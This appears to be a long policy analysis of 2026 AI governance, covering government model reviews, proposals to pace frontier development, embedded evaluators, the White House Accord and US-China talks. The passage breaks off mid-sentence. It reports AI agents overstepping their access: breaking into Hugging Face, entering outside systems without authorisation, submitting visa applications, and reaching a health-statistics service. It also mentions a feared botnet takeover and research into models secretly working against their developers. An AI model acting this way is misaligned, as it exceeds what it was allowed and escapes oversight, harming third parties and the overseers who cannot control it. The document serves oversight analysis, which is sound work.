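On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners, at the government's request. Altman called this "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. The administration approved a broad release on 8 July. The limited release resembled the partner stage in the order, but the order does not mention an official approval. Both steps took place several weeks before the framework existed.

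The liberal Center for American Progress argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that these events made the review voluntary in name only. Conner, who later listed the open questions about the framework, wrote the piece. Some on the right agree. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Semafor that the administration was concocting a "de facto licensing regime".

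This argument depends on whether taking part protects a developer from a restriction. Suppose that a review delays a release by *w* days, that refusing it raises the chance of a restriction by *q*, and that a restriction lasts *L* days. If the developer cares only about lost days, it should take part when

*qL* > *w*.

With *L* at 18 days, as in June, a review that delays release by the full 30 days is never worthwhile, even if refusing it makes a restriction certain. But a developer can submit a model while it finishes its own tests. If the review then adds only three days, taking part is worthwhile when refusing would raise the probability of a restriction by more than about 17 percentage points. The developer has more reason to take part if it expects a longer restriction, or thinks that withdrawing a product from customers is worse than launching it late.

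However, Anthropic had cooperated with government testing since 2024 and was restricted anyway. If a developer faces the same risk whether or not it takes part, *q* is zero and the threat gives it no reason to join. OpenAI evidently thought it wise to comply, but this does not show that refusing would have brought a penalty. Developers also had other reasons to accept a review, including help in finding dangerous flaws and the chance to avoid stricter laws.

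The order is therefore voluntary as written, and no company is known to have suffered for refusing a review under it. But the government has already used another law to take one developer's models off the market, so other developers cannot treat its requests as purely optional. Sacks had warned that a voluntary review would become licensing. The strongest pressure came instead from export controls, which the government could have used without the order.

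### Making the 30 days binding

The administration has not asked Congress to make the review mandatory, and its September accord with six companies relied on what Trump called "self-policing", as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reported. But Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal already had a bill to require reviews by the Energy Department when Trump signed the June order.

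On 10 November, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act. It would require developers to give the NSA access to the most powerful models before their first release or after substantial changes, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to check whether the models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

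The bill keeps the order's time limit but attaches consequences to it. A developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing its model. If the government did not finish its review in time, the developer could release the model without carrying them out, which would give officials a strong reason to meet the deadline.

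## The 2026 calls to slow frontier development

In an open letter dated 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to begin immediately, include every key developer and be open to outside verification. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange the pause quickly. Elon Musk signed the letter and announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

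No leading laboratory stopped. None could check whether its rivals had stopped, and there was no penalty for continuing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody had a good use for the extra time. He compared studying the alignment of models at that time to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, because the models could not act coherently on their own or deceive people to any significant degree. By 2026 he thought researchers could learn a great deal from current models, and he wanted the industry to slow down.

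### Tools instead of a pause

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published that July and signed by 1,171 employees of frontier developers, made a more modest request. It asked the US government to back an international project to build technical and institutional tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and several senior people at Google.

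The signatories argued that the world might need the option to slow frontier development, but that competition kept each company and country from slowing alone, and nobody had the tools to slow them all together. People could support building those tools whether or not they thought a pause was needed, which probably helped the statement attract so many signatures.

John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. In the earlier assurance game, each developer slows only if it thinks its rival is at least two-thirds likely to do the same. Even if each learns privately that the other would also like to slow together, each may still race because it suspects that its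 rival doubts that it will slow. Signing the same public statement removes some of that suspicion, so each may now put the chance of the other slowing above two-thirds, even though neither developer's preferences have changed.

A signature is still weak evidence of what a developer will do. In the same game, even a developer that intends to race benefits if its rival slows, so it too has a reason to persuade its rival to slow. The game theorist Robert Aumann described this problem in 1990. The signatories' comments were also personal and did not bind their employers. Schulman wanted the laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

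### Amodei's three steps

Amodei published his essay on 12 September. He had changed his mind because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objected that he had not explained how he reached this prediction.

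Amodei used "pacing" to mean that companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and that outsiders would confirm it. He proposed three steps.

Each frontier developer would first admit embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside the company with access like an employee's. They would have offices, badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). They would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for anyone else.

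Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law made this difficult.

The last step was agreement with authoritarian governments, chiefly China's. Amodei ranked the possible agreements by difficulty. The easiest would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. An agreement to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder. A "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, which he compared to Cold War caps on missiles, would be harder still. The hardest would be a full pause, which he thought unlikely, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*.

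Amodei wrote that in the second step, democracies could slow down by no more than their lead over China, or Chinese projects that had not slowed down would pull ahead. In September he had hoped to gain "even an extra year or two" for safety work, but in November he said that American companies were rarely more than six to twelve months ahead. On these figures, democracies acting alone could gain a year at best. That helps explain why he also wanted tighter controls on chip exports, which might lengthen the lead.

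### Endorsements and commitments

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Most of them committed to much less than their endorsements suggest.

Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators with employee-like access. This promise of inspection was the only new commitment among the replies. Altman did not offer to slow down by any particular amount.

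Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he later said research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would leave much of the danger Amodei described, because a developer can use an unreleased model to build its successor. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, made no promise but called the direction correct and said the details needed working through.

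According to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express, President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them.

David Sacks challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, the essay was "just another bid for regulatory capture". His challenge is partly fair, since the two companies could do a good deal alone if they meant what they said. But a developer that wants to slow down only if others do is not lying when it declines to go first.

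### Finding something to limit

To slow down together, developers need a measure that each can check in the others. The New Indian Express pointed out that outsiders cannot measure AI's rate of self-improvement the way they can count missiles by satellite. A data centre training a new model looks much like one running an existing model for customers.

In November Amodei suggested a limit that is easier to define, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a new frontier model to help build a more capable one. It was among the principles for legislation in his sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Amodei compared the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, Gupta reported in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model*.

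Such a wait would slow development more when models take less time to build. Suppose a developer must wait *W* days before using a model to help build its successor, which then takes *T* days. The developer can complete at most 365/(*T* + *W*) generations of models a year.

| Days to build a model | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
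| 30 | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |

A 90-day wait cuts the rate by a third if building takes 180 days and by three-quarters if it takes 30. The rule would therefore restrict developers most if AI began to build its successors quickly, which is the case Amodei worries about. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, which would slow development much less.

The calculation assumes that a developer makes no progress while it waits, but the developer could keep working with the previous model or take a bigger step with each generation. Anthropic's rule also exempts work on alignment and security, so somebody has to decide which research counts as safety work.

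Other proposals limit inputs. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* suggests that the United States and China agree on how many gigawatts of new data centres each may build. Large power supplies are easier to verify than training methods. But the cap would also restrict services unrelated to self-improvement, and better algorithms would let developers do more with the same power. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* has the same problem with its limits on chips.

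Evaluators with access to a company may be able to measure its pace of development directly. METR examined Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff, and estimated that the company was improving its models at "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. An agreed limit would need similar figures from every developer, including those that don't want to give METR access.

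Developers that stay out of an agreement can undo it even if most of the others are trustworthy. Suppose one racing rival is enough to make slowing a mistake, and each rival has a 90% chance of slowing, independently of the rest. The chance that all of them slow is 73% with three rivals, which is above the two-thirds that the assurance game requires, but 65.6% with four, which is just below it. Amodei's answer is regulation, which he called the most effective method because it also covers companies that would not cooperate voluntarily.

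AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* goes further. The first of its four options is a temporary, mandatory pause on improving the capabilities of frontier models, including those used only internally. The project believes the US government could require American companies to slow down today with little preparation. A mandate would bind American developers that are unwilling to slow down, but the government would have to be willing to impose it.

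### Stopping together

A conditional pause at one company may let its rivals take the lead. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a way to avoid this in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause some of its research, and the other developers would learn of the result and pause related work. All of them would then study the danger and resume only after meeting agreed safety conditions.

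Alaga and Schuett described four versions of the scheme. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement to pause, or hire one auditor to test all their models and stop if any failed. In the fourth version, the law would require the tests and the pauses.

Such a scheme makes it less damaging for a developer to report a danger in its own model, because its rivals stop too. It also protects the leading developer. The leader's model will often be the first to fail a test, and the others would then have to stop before catching up, so they may refuse to join.

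The scheme might also be illegal, because American antitrust law forbids many agreements between competitors to restrict supply, and a joint decision to hold back new models could look like one. Amodei wanted an antitrust waiver for this kind of coordination. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to address safety. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse" and set out a way to structure safety talks in the meantime.

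Amodei and Altman may both be right, because they had different actions in mind. A company can admit evaluators, publish its tests or delay its own model without making an agreement with a competitor. A shared limit on release dates or training runs is legally riskier, and a court might find an unwritten agreement if rivals signalled their plans and then acted alike. An antitrust exemption is also risky, because companies that meet to discuss delays could also discuss prices or ways to keep out newcomers. Companies can already ask the Justice Department to say whether it intends to challenge a specific plan. Such a request would test whether the law is really the obstacle, and would be much narrower than a general exemption.

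### Evaluators move in

By early December 2026, no developers had announced a joint limit on the pace of their work. The most visible result of the September promises was that outsiders had started working inside two companies.

Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business Faculty would lead the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Accenture already had a joint business group with Anthropic, and that a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. It also reported that Accenture and Anthropic each expected to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* described this as Anthropic paying Accenture $1 billion, which seems to be a misreading.

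METR's role is closer to what Amodei had described. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic announced the arrangement on 15 October. Six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their findings, and METR may dispute the redactions in public without revealing the redacted material.

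These terms followed a dispute. Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, to protect their trade secrets. Anthropic is now developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. The highest tier adds employee-like access. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, started in the lowest tier by reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

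METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but critics question its independence as well. The American Conservative noted that a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, which helps fund METR, now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president.

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo's team of six will spend four months examining whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. It will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

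thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that the arrangement fell short of Altman's pledge. Evaluators get some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, depending on the assessment, which is less than an employee's ongoing access. OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention what Altman had promised in September.

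Even limited access can help with the assurance problem. METR now works with both companies, so each may get an account of the other from an evaluator it trusts. This resembles Alaga and Schuett's shared auditor, except that neither company has agreed to stop if the other's model fails. The evaluators also have no power to stop either company. Amodei compared them to supervisors in banks, but Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replied that bank supervisors are effective only because serious government penalties back them up.

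On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had also moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the first stage of training, from November to January, and would wait longer if its safety work was not ready. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that more than 100 employees moved to safety work.

Rivals have little reason to count on this delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original date or would see the training start. METR may now be able to check when training starts, but not when Anthropic originally intended to start it. Tech Trenches accepted that Anthropic had probably delayed something, because the company had already told investors about a delay of "more than a month" in its share prospectus of 26 October, where a false statement would carry legal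 risk.

### Who would gain

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that the man calling for a slowdown was leading the race at the time. Il Foglio compared the plan to a familiar business strategy in which a company accepts a burden, then asks the state to impose it on competitors less able to bear it.

This objection is stronger against some parts of the plan than others. Audits and mandatory risk assessments have fixed costs, which large companies can absorb more easily than small ones. The waiting period applies to models at the frontier, so it would restrict the leaders first and might let others catch up. But Amodei also wrote that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and if everyone slows equally, the leader stays in front. The leader's motives have no bearing on whether the danger is real, but they are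 a good reason to let somebody else set the limits.

Anthropic's stock offering made people more suspicious. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) observed that the company had reportedly filed for the offering days before an earlier call, in June, for a slowdown. Karpf noted that Amodei was not worried enough in September to postpone it. Anthropic went ahead on 19 November and raised $81 billion, the most ever. OpenAI decided not to go public in 2026 because, Altman said, it had too much safety work to do. Delaying a large reward is somewhat better evidence of sacrifice, although a company whose agents had recently attacked others might have wanted to wait anyway.

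Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the training delay. Its prospectus had already disclosed a delay, and funds that track MSCI's global indexes had to buy the stock by the close that day, so the rise does not show that investors saw safety as profitable.

The objection about China is harder to answer. Sacks and others argued that a slowdown would let a rival with no such worries catch up. If Chinese developers kept their pace, Anthropic's six-week delay would use up between 12% and 23% of a lead of six to twelve months. One such delay would leave most of the lead intact, but a series of them would use up too much of it. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepted that the United States could not just stop while China continued, but thought that Amodei had asserted the danger of a Chinese lead more than demonstrated it. Bauschard asked which capabilities the lead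 concerned and how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination.

Amodei's remedy may also make agreement with China harder. He wanted to restrict China's access to chips while inviting it to cooperate. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the state-run *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to curb Chinese development. The New Indian Express described a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which, under some conditions, the leader pauses while the country behind sprints to catch up. In the model, the country behind stops sprinting when it comes to expect a worse catastrophe, but not when its chip supply is cut. Sharing evidence about incidents might therefore do more for an agreement than export controls, though the controls could still gain time if no agreement is reached.

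Other critics think pacing is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reported that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei calls even a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build such AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi wanted him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that every relevant party joined. The argument about authoritarian states would then no longer apply, and Amodei would have to rely on his other two reasons.

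## The White House Accord and the dates set in December 2026

On 29 September 2026, seventeen days after Amodei called for a slower pace, President Trump and executives of six companies signed a short document that did not commit anyone to slowing down. Its full title was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that the document uses "super intelligence" simply to mean AI, because Trump prefers the term.

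Chief executives signed for five of the companies: Amodei for Anthropic, Musk for xAI, Zuckerberg for Meta, Sundar Pichai for Google and Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for the sixth. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft and Amazon had both joined the 2023 pledges and the Seoul commitments.

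### Four layers of checks

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the accord's text. The accord starts from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", and the signatories promised four layers of controls and audits.

The first layer is a set of internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, both during training and after release. The controls cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and must also keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways. That promise followed a series of incidents. Infosecurity Magazine noted that Anthropic had reported four cases of its models entering outside systems without authorisation, and that OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents.

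An internal team then checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes any faults. An external auditor or evaluator independently makes the same check. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts on the findings.

The companies also promised to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. They said that, as the technology develops, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but they committed to the steps whether or not a law required them.

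Large companies check their financial accounts in much the same way, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside auditor and a board committee. But a listed company's outside auditor applies common accounting standards and publishes an opinion, and a regulator can punish false accounts. PYMNTS pointed out that the accord contains no penalties and no duty to publish audit results. Business Standard observed that it also has no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could pass audits of very different difficulty.

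The White House Accord originally had no dates. It still doesn't require a company to finish an audit before releasing a model, which limits its effect on the timing of safety measures. The government has no role in any of the accord's four layers, whereas under the June executive order it examines models itself.

### How it came about

In early September, the administration had been considering two designs for an AI regulator, both run by industry. Constantin (2026) reported in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* that Zuckerberg had phoned Trump about the proposal. Trump opposed new rules and a slowdown because he wanted to stay ahead of China, but some companies were asking for regulation. Amodei, for example, had called regulation the most effective way to slow everyone down.

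The accord seems to have started at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, the week before the signing. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) cites an unnamed source for this. Zuckerberg sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, and they discussed concerns about AI regulation, according to the summary in NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026). Zuckerberg then talked to Huang about principles that the main companies could agree on before their next meeting with Trump. He circulated a draft, and Huang helped bring in the others.

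The meeting with Trump gave the companies a deadline, as a summit does for governments. They had a text ready in about a week, but it left the difficult questions about tests and enforcement for later. Zuckerberg described the result to reporters as "a start" and something "the whole industry could come to". A text that every signatory must accept tends to contain only what the least willing one will tolerate, and these signatories disagreed about a lot. Meta, for instance, had refused to sign the EU's code of practice, while Anthropic was asking for legislation.

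The accord gave Trump a response to the summer's break-ins that required no new law, and he promised the companies nothing specific in return. The companies got terms they had written themselves. For those that wanted regulation, the accord includes one sentence about it, which does not commit anyone to support a bill.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies were "really going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Johnson told reporters that it "sets forth expectations", which is close to Krasner's definition of a regime. Trump also described it as "almost like a constitution" (The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*). The comparison is poor because a constitution mostly settles who decides what, and the accord contains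 little about that.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Clayton chairs it.

The task force's first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The task force's leaders warned AI companies that delayed notification and inadequate corrective action would "not be tolerated". Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about break-ins and similar problems.

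Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period to work out how the government should handle AI. By that count, the period ends on 12 February 2027. The task force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, cites a White House account, relayed by Bloomberg, that the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting.

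Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and Clayton run a working group on the accord. The accord therefore has named officials responsible for following it up, which the 2023 pledges never had.

### What the companies agreed in December

On 3 December, members of the task force met representatives of the six signatories. SpaceX attended for xAI, which it now owns. The table below is based on the White House statement as quoted by CNA (2026) and, for the technical controls, by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026).

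| Step | Date | Strength of the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team | 31 December 2026 | Agreed |
| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | Agreed |
| Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | 31 December 2026 | Agreed |
| Have minimum internal standards for controls | 31 January 2027 | Committed |
| Hold a board committee meeting to review compliance with the accord | 31 January 2027 | "Will aim" |

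The companies agreed or committed to four of the steps but only "will aim" to take the fifth, a board meeting. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) applies "will aim" to the measures in general, but in the quoted statement it covers only the board meeting. A company whose board committee does not meet until March could therefore claim that it had kept its word. The weaker wording is odd because a board meeting is among the easiest of the five steps to arrange. The companies may have been reluctant to make a promise on behalf of directors who were not present.

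The companies set no date for having the technical controls in place. By the end of December, each company need only announce when it expects to have them, and it may choose that date itself. Faisal noted that there is also no date for completing an audit.

The order of the steps is also awkward. Under the accord, the external auditor assesses whether a company's controls work as intended, but the company must hire the auditor a month before it needs even minimum standards for those controls. An auditor hired early could help write better standards, but it would then be assessing the company against standards it helped write, which is a conflict of interest that financial auditors are supposed to avoid.

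These companies gave themselves 28 days to find an auditor, while the Seoul signatories had 265 days to publish a safety framework. The companies probably would not have agreed to such a short deadline if they had been starting from nothing, and at least two had already begun. Anthropic had brought in Accenture and METR, and OpenAI had signed agreements with four evaluators in November. If these two met the December date, it would be weak evidence that the date had changed anything. Whom xAI, Meta, Google and Nvidia choose, and how much access they give, would be more informative.

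Even at Anthropic, it is unclear who would count as an auditor. The accord allows an "auditor or evaluator", but the December statement refers to hiring an auditor, and METR takes no money from AI companies. Accenture is a paid contractor, so it fits that wording more clearly, but it is less independent than METR because it also has a joint business group with Anthropic.

### What a date adds without a penalty

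Before December, a company that had done nothing about the accord had not broken it, because it could always say that it was getting ready. A date makes it possible to miss. Suppose that keeping a promise costs a company *c*, that it loses *L* in trust and business if people learn that it broke the promise, and that they learn this with probability *r*. Keeping the promise is worthwhile when

*rL* > *c*.

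With *c* at 10 and *L* at 30, the company keeps its promise only if *r*, the chance of exposure, is above one in three. Without a date, *r* is close to zero because at no point could anyone say that the company had failed. Setting a date can raise *r* but does not change *L*. A fine of 20 for an exposed failure would raise *L* to 50, and a one-in-five chance of exposure would then be enough.

The rise in *r* differs between the five steps. The roadmap has to be announced, so everyone will notice if a company doesn't produce one. The auditors are nearly as easy to check, since a company that has hired a respected auditor will want people to know. If five of the six companies name theirs by New Year, the sixth company's silence will look like a missed deadline. Outsiders can hardly observe the other three steps. A company can call some existing staff its internal team, and it has no duty to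 publish its standards or the minutes of its board committee.

Clayton and Cairncross's working group is in the best position to report a missed date, because it can ask the companies directly. But Trump signed the accord, so a missed date would embarrass him too. The White House also has a poor record on disclosure. In August it announced that its review framework was finished but didn't let outsiders see it. Faisal reports that communication with the task force will run through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry association, though this rests on a single weak source. If so, an association that the companies fund will stand between them and the officials who follow up on their promises.

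Whether the auditors can publish their findings depends on their contracts. METR's terms with Anthropic allow it to publish, while SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval. Trump expects rival companies to expose one another's lapses, and they have a motive to. But they can't see inside one another, and any company that accuses a rival risks being accused in return. That leaves journalists and watchdog groups such as the Midas Project, which graded the Seoul signatories nine days after the Paris summit opened. It could do the same in January for the steps that leave public evidence.

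Making a false claim would be riskier for a company than missing a date. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and Google, Meta, Nvidia and Anthropic have shareholders who could sue over misleading statements. A company that falls behind is therefore more likely to stay silent or describe its progress vaguely than to claim falsely that it has hired an auditor.

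The task force's timetable may add some pressure, because its 120 days end less than two weeks after the January deadline. A company that misses both dates would give officials a reason to propose binding rules just as they decide what to recommend. That threat is weak as long as Trump opposes such rules. By contrast, PYMNTS reported that the European Central Bank (ECB) had given the largest eurozone banks until 31 October to show how they would defend themselves against AI-driven attacks. The banks have to take that deadline seriously because the ECB also supervises them.

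### Auditors by statute

State legislators have proposed a stricter alternative, in which the law provides for auditors. Under Illinois SB 315, outside auditors would check frontier developers. California's SB 813, as first drafted in 2025, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits. California's AB 1405, also introduced in 2025, would require auditors to register with the state.

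Measures like these make the alternative to the accord worse for developers, since a developer that avoids the accord's audits may instead face audits under several differing state laws. But the accord also gives developers an argument against such laws, because they can tell legislators that they already have auditors. That argument will be much weaker if the audits stay secret.

### Whether the meetings can decide anything

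The accord contains three of Krasner's elements in at least a basic form. The signatories believe that models may behave in unintended ways and that layered checks can catch this. They accept a norm that a developer should let others test its controls. The four layers and their December dates are rules, though rather loose ones.

The remaining element is a decision-making procedure. The promise of regular meetings is weak evidence of one by itself, because the accord does not specify who calls them, how the companies adopt a standard, or what happens if one of them objects. But Krasner allowed procedures to be implicit, and the meeting of 3 December produced a collective decision that turned an undated promise into five dated steps, which all six companies accepted. Government officials took part, so it was not quite the industry meeting that the accord describes, but it suggests that the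 group has a working way to change its rules.

The Accord has no comparable way to apply its terms. Nobody is responsible for declaring that a company missed a date, judging whether an auditor is independent enough, or deciding what should follow from a bad audit. Each board committee can order changes at its own company, but it answers to that company's shareholders. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so even directors who call themselves independent owe him their seats.

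The accord has also not yet required anyone to act against a short-term interest, the other half of the test. Forming a team and hiring an auditor are small expenses for companies of this size. A real sacrifice would come later, if a company held back a finished model because an auditor found that its controls did not work. The lack of a procedure could matter as early as 1 January, if one of the six companies has no auditor to name.

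## The US-China dialogue and the call for agreed limits by the end of 2026

In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments gave themselves until November to hold another round of talks on AI. A year earlier, a group of scientists and former politicians had asked all governments to agree on limits for AI by the end of 2026. The two governments could choose how much to finish by November, while the campaigners were asking for far more and had no power over the governments that would have to agree to the limits.

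### One dialogue with two names

In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi first agreed to start a government dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*. Two weeks before their next summit, in Washington, the conservative think tank Heritage Foundation (2026) expected it to be little more than a "maintenance check" on the promises made in Beijing.

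According to the Chinese commerce ministry, in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, trade officials preparing the Washington summit held a first session of the AI dialogue during their talks from 20 to 23 September. The ministry said they placed the dialogue under the existing trade consultations, led by Chinese vice premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* described the November talks as the first, but both governments referred to a "next" meeting, which fits the ministry's version better.

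Each government then published its own summary. The table compares the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), as quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), with Chinese statements, mainly Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

| Point | American text | Chinese texts |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
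| Purpose | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next meeting | By November 2026 | In November, or before the end of November |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI-related incidents" |

The White House reported that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". Asked about this, a Chinese spokesperson said China respected the American choice of term, according to Global Times' *China respects US choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). China kept using "artificial intelligence". The difference is harmless as long as American officials use their term to mean AI in general, but it could lead to a dispute over whether an accident with an ordinary model is an "SI incident".

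The governments disagreed more seriously about where the dialogue should lead. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance", Stan reported. The day Stan's article appeared, the Chinese foreign ministry called the dialogue an "important pathway" for AI that benefits everyone, and wanted the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI. Talks can begin without settling this disagreement, but it will matter if they ever produce a rule that other countries would have to follow.

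### A channel without a threshold

Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that some people compared the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone". Berkowitz added that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not explain these points, who would staff the channel, or what should follow an alert. The governments may have settled some of these points in private.

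A recent incident shows why the threshold for reporting is difficult to set. OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian service for health insurance statistics during an internal exercise in June. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, the US government would have had to decide whether the incident was serious enough to report.

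Christopher LaRoche, whose article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* EconoTimes summarised, argued that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. A calculation with invented numbers supports him. Suppose Chinese officials find an American AI agent in a power company's network, and think there is a 30% chance that it is a deliberate attack and a 70% chance that it is an accident. Assume that the United States never sends an alert about a deliberate attack. If it reports half of all accidents and no alert arrives, the probability of an attack rises to

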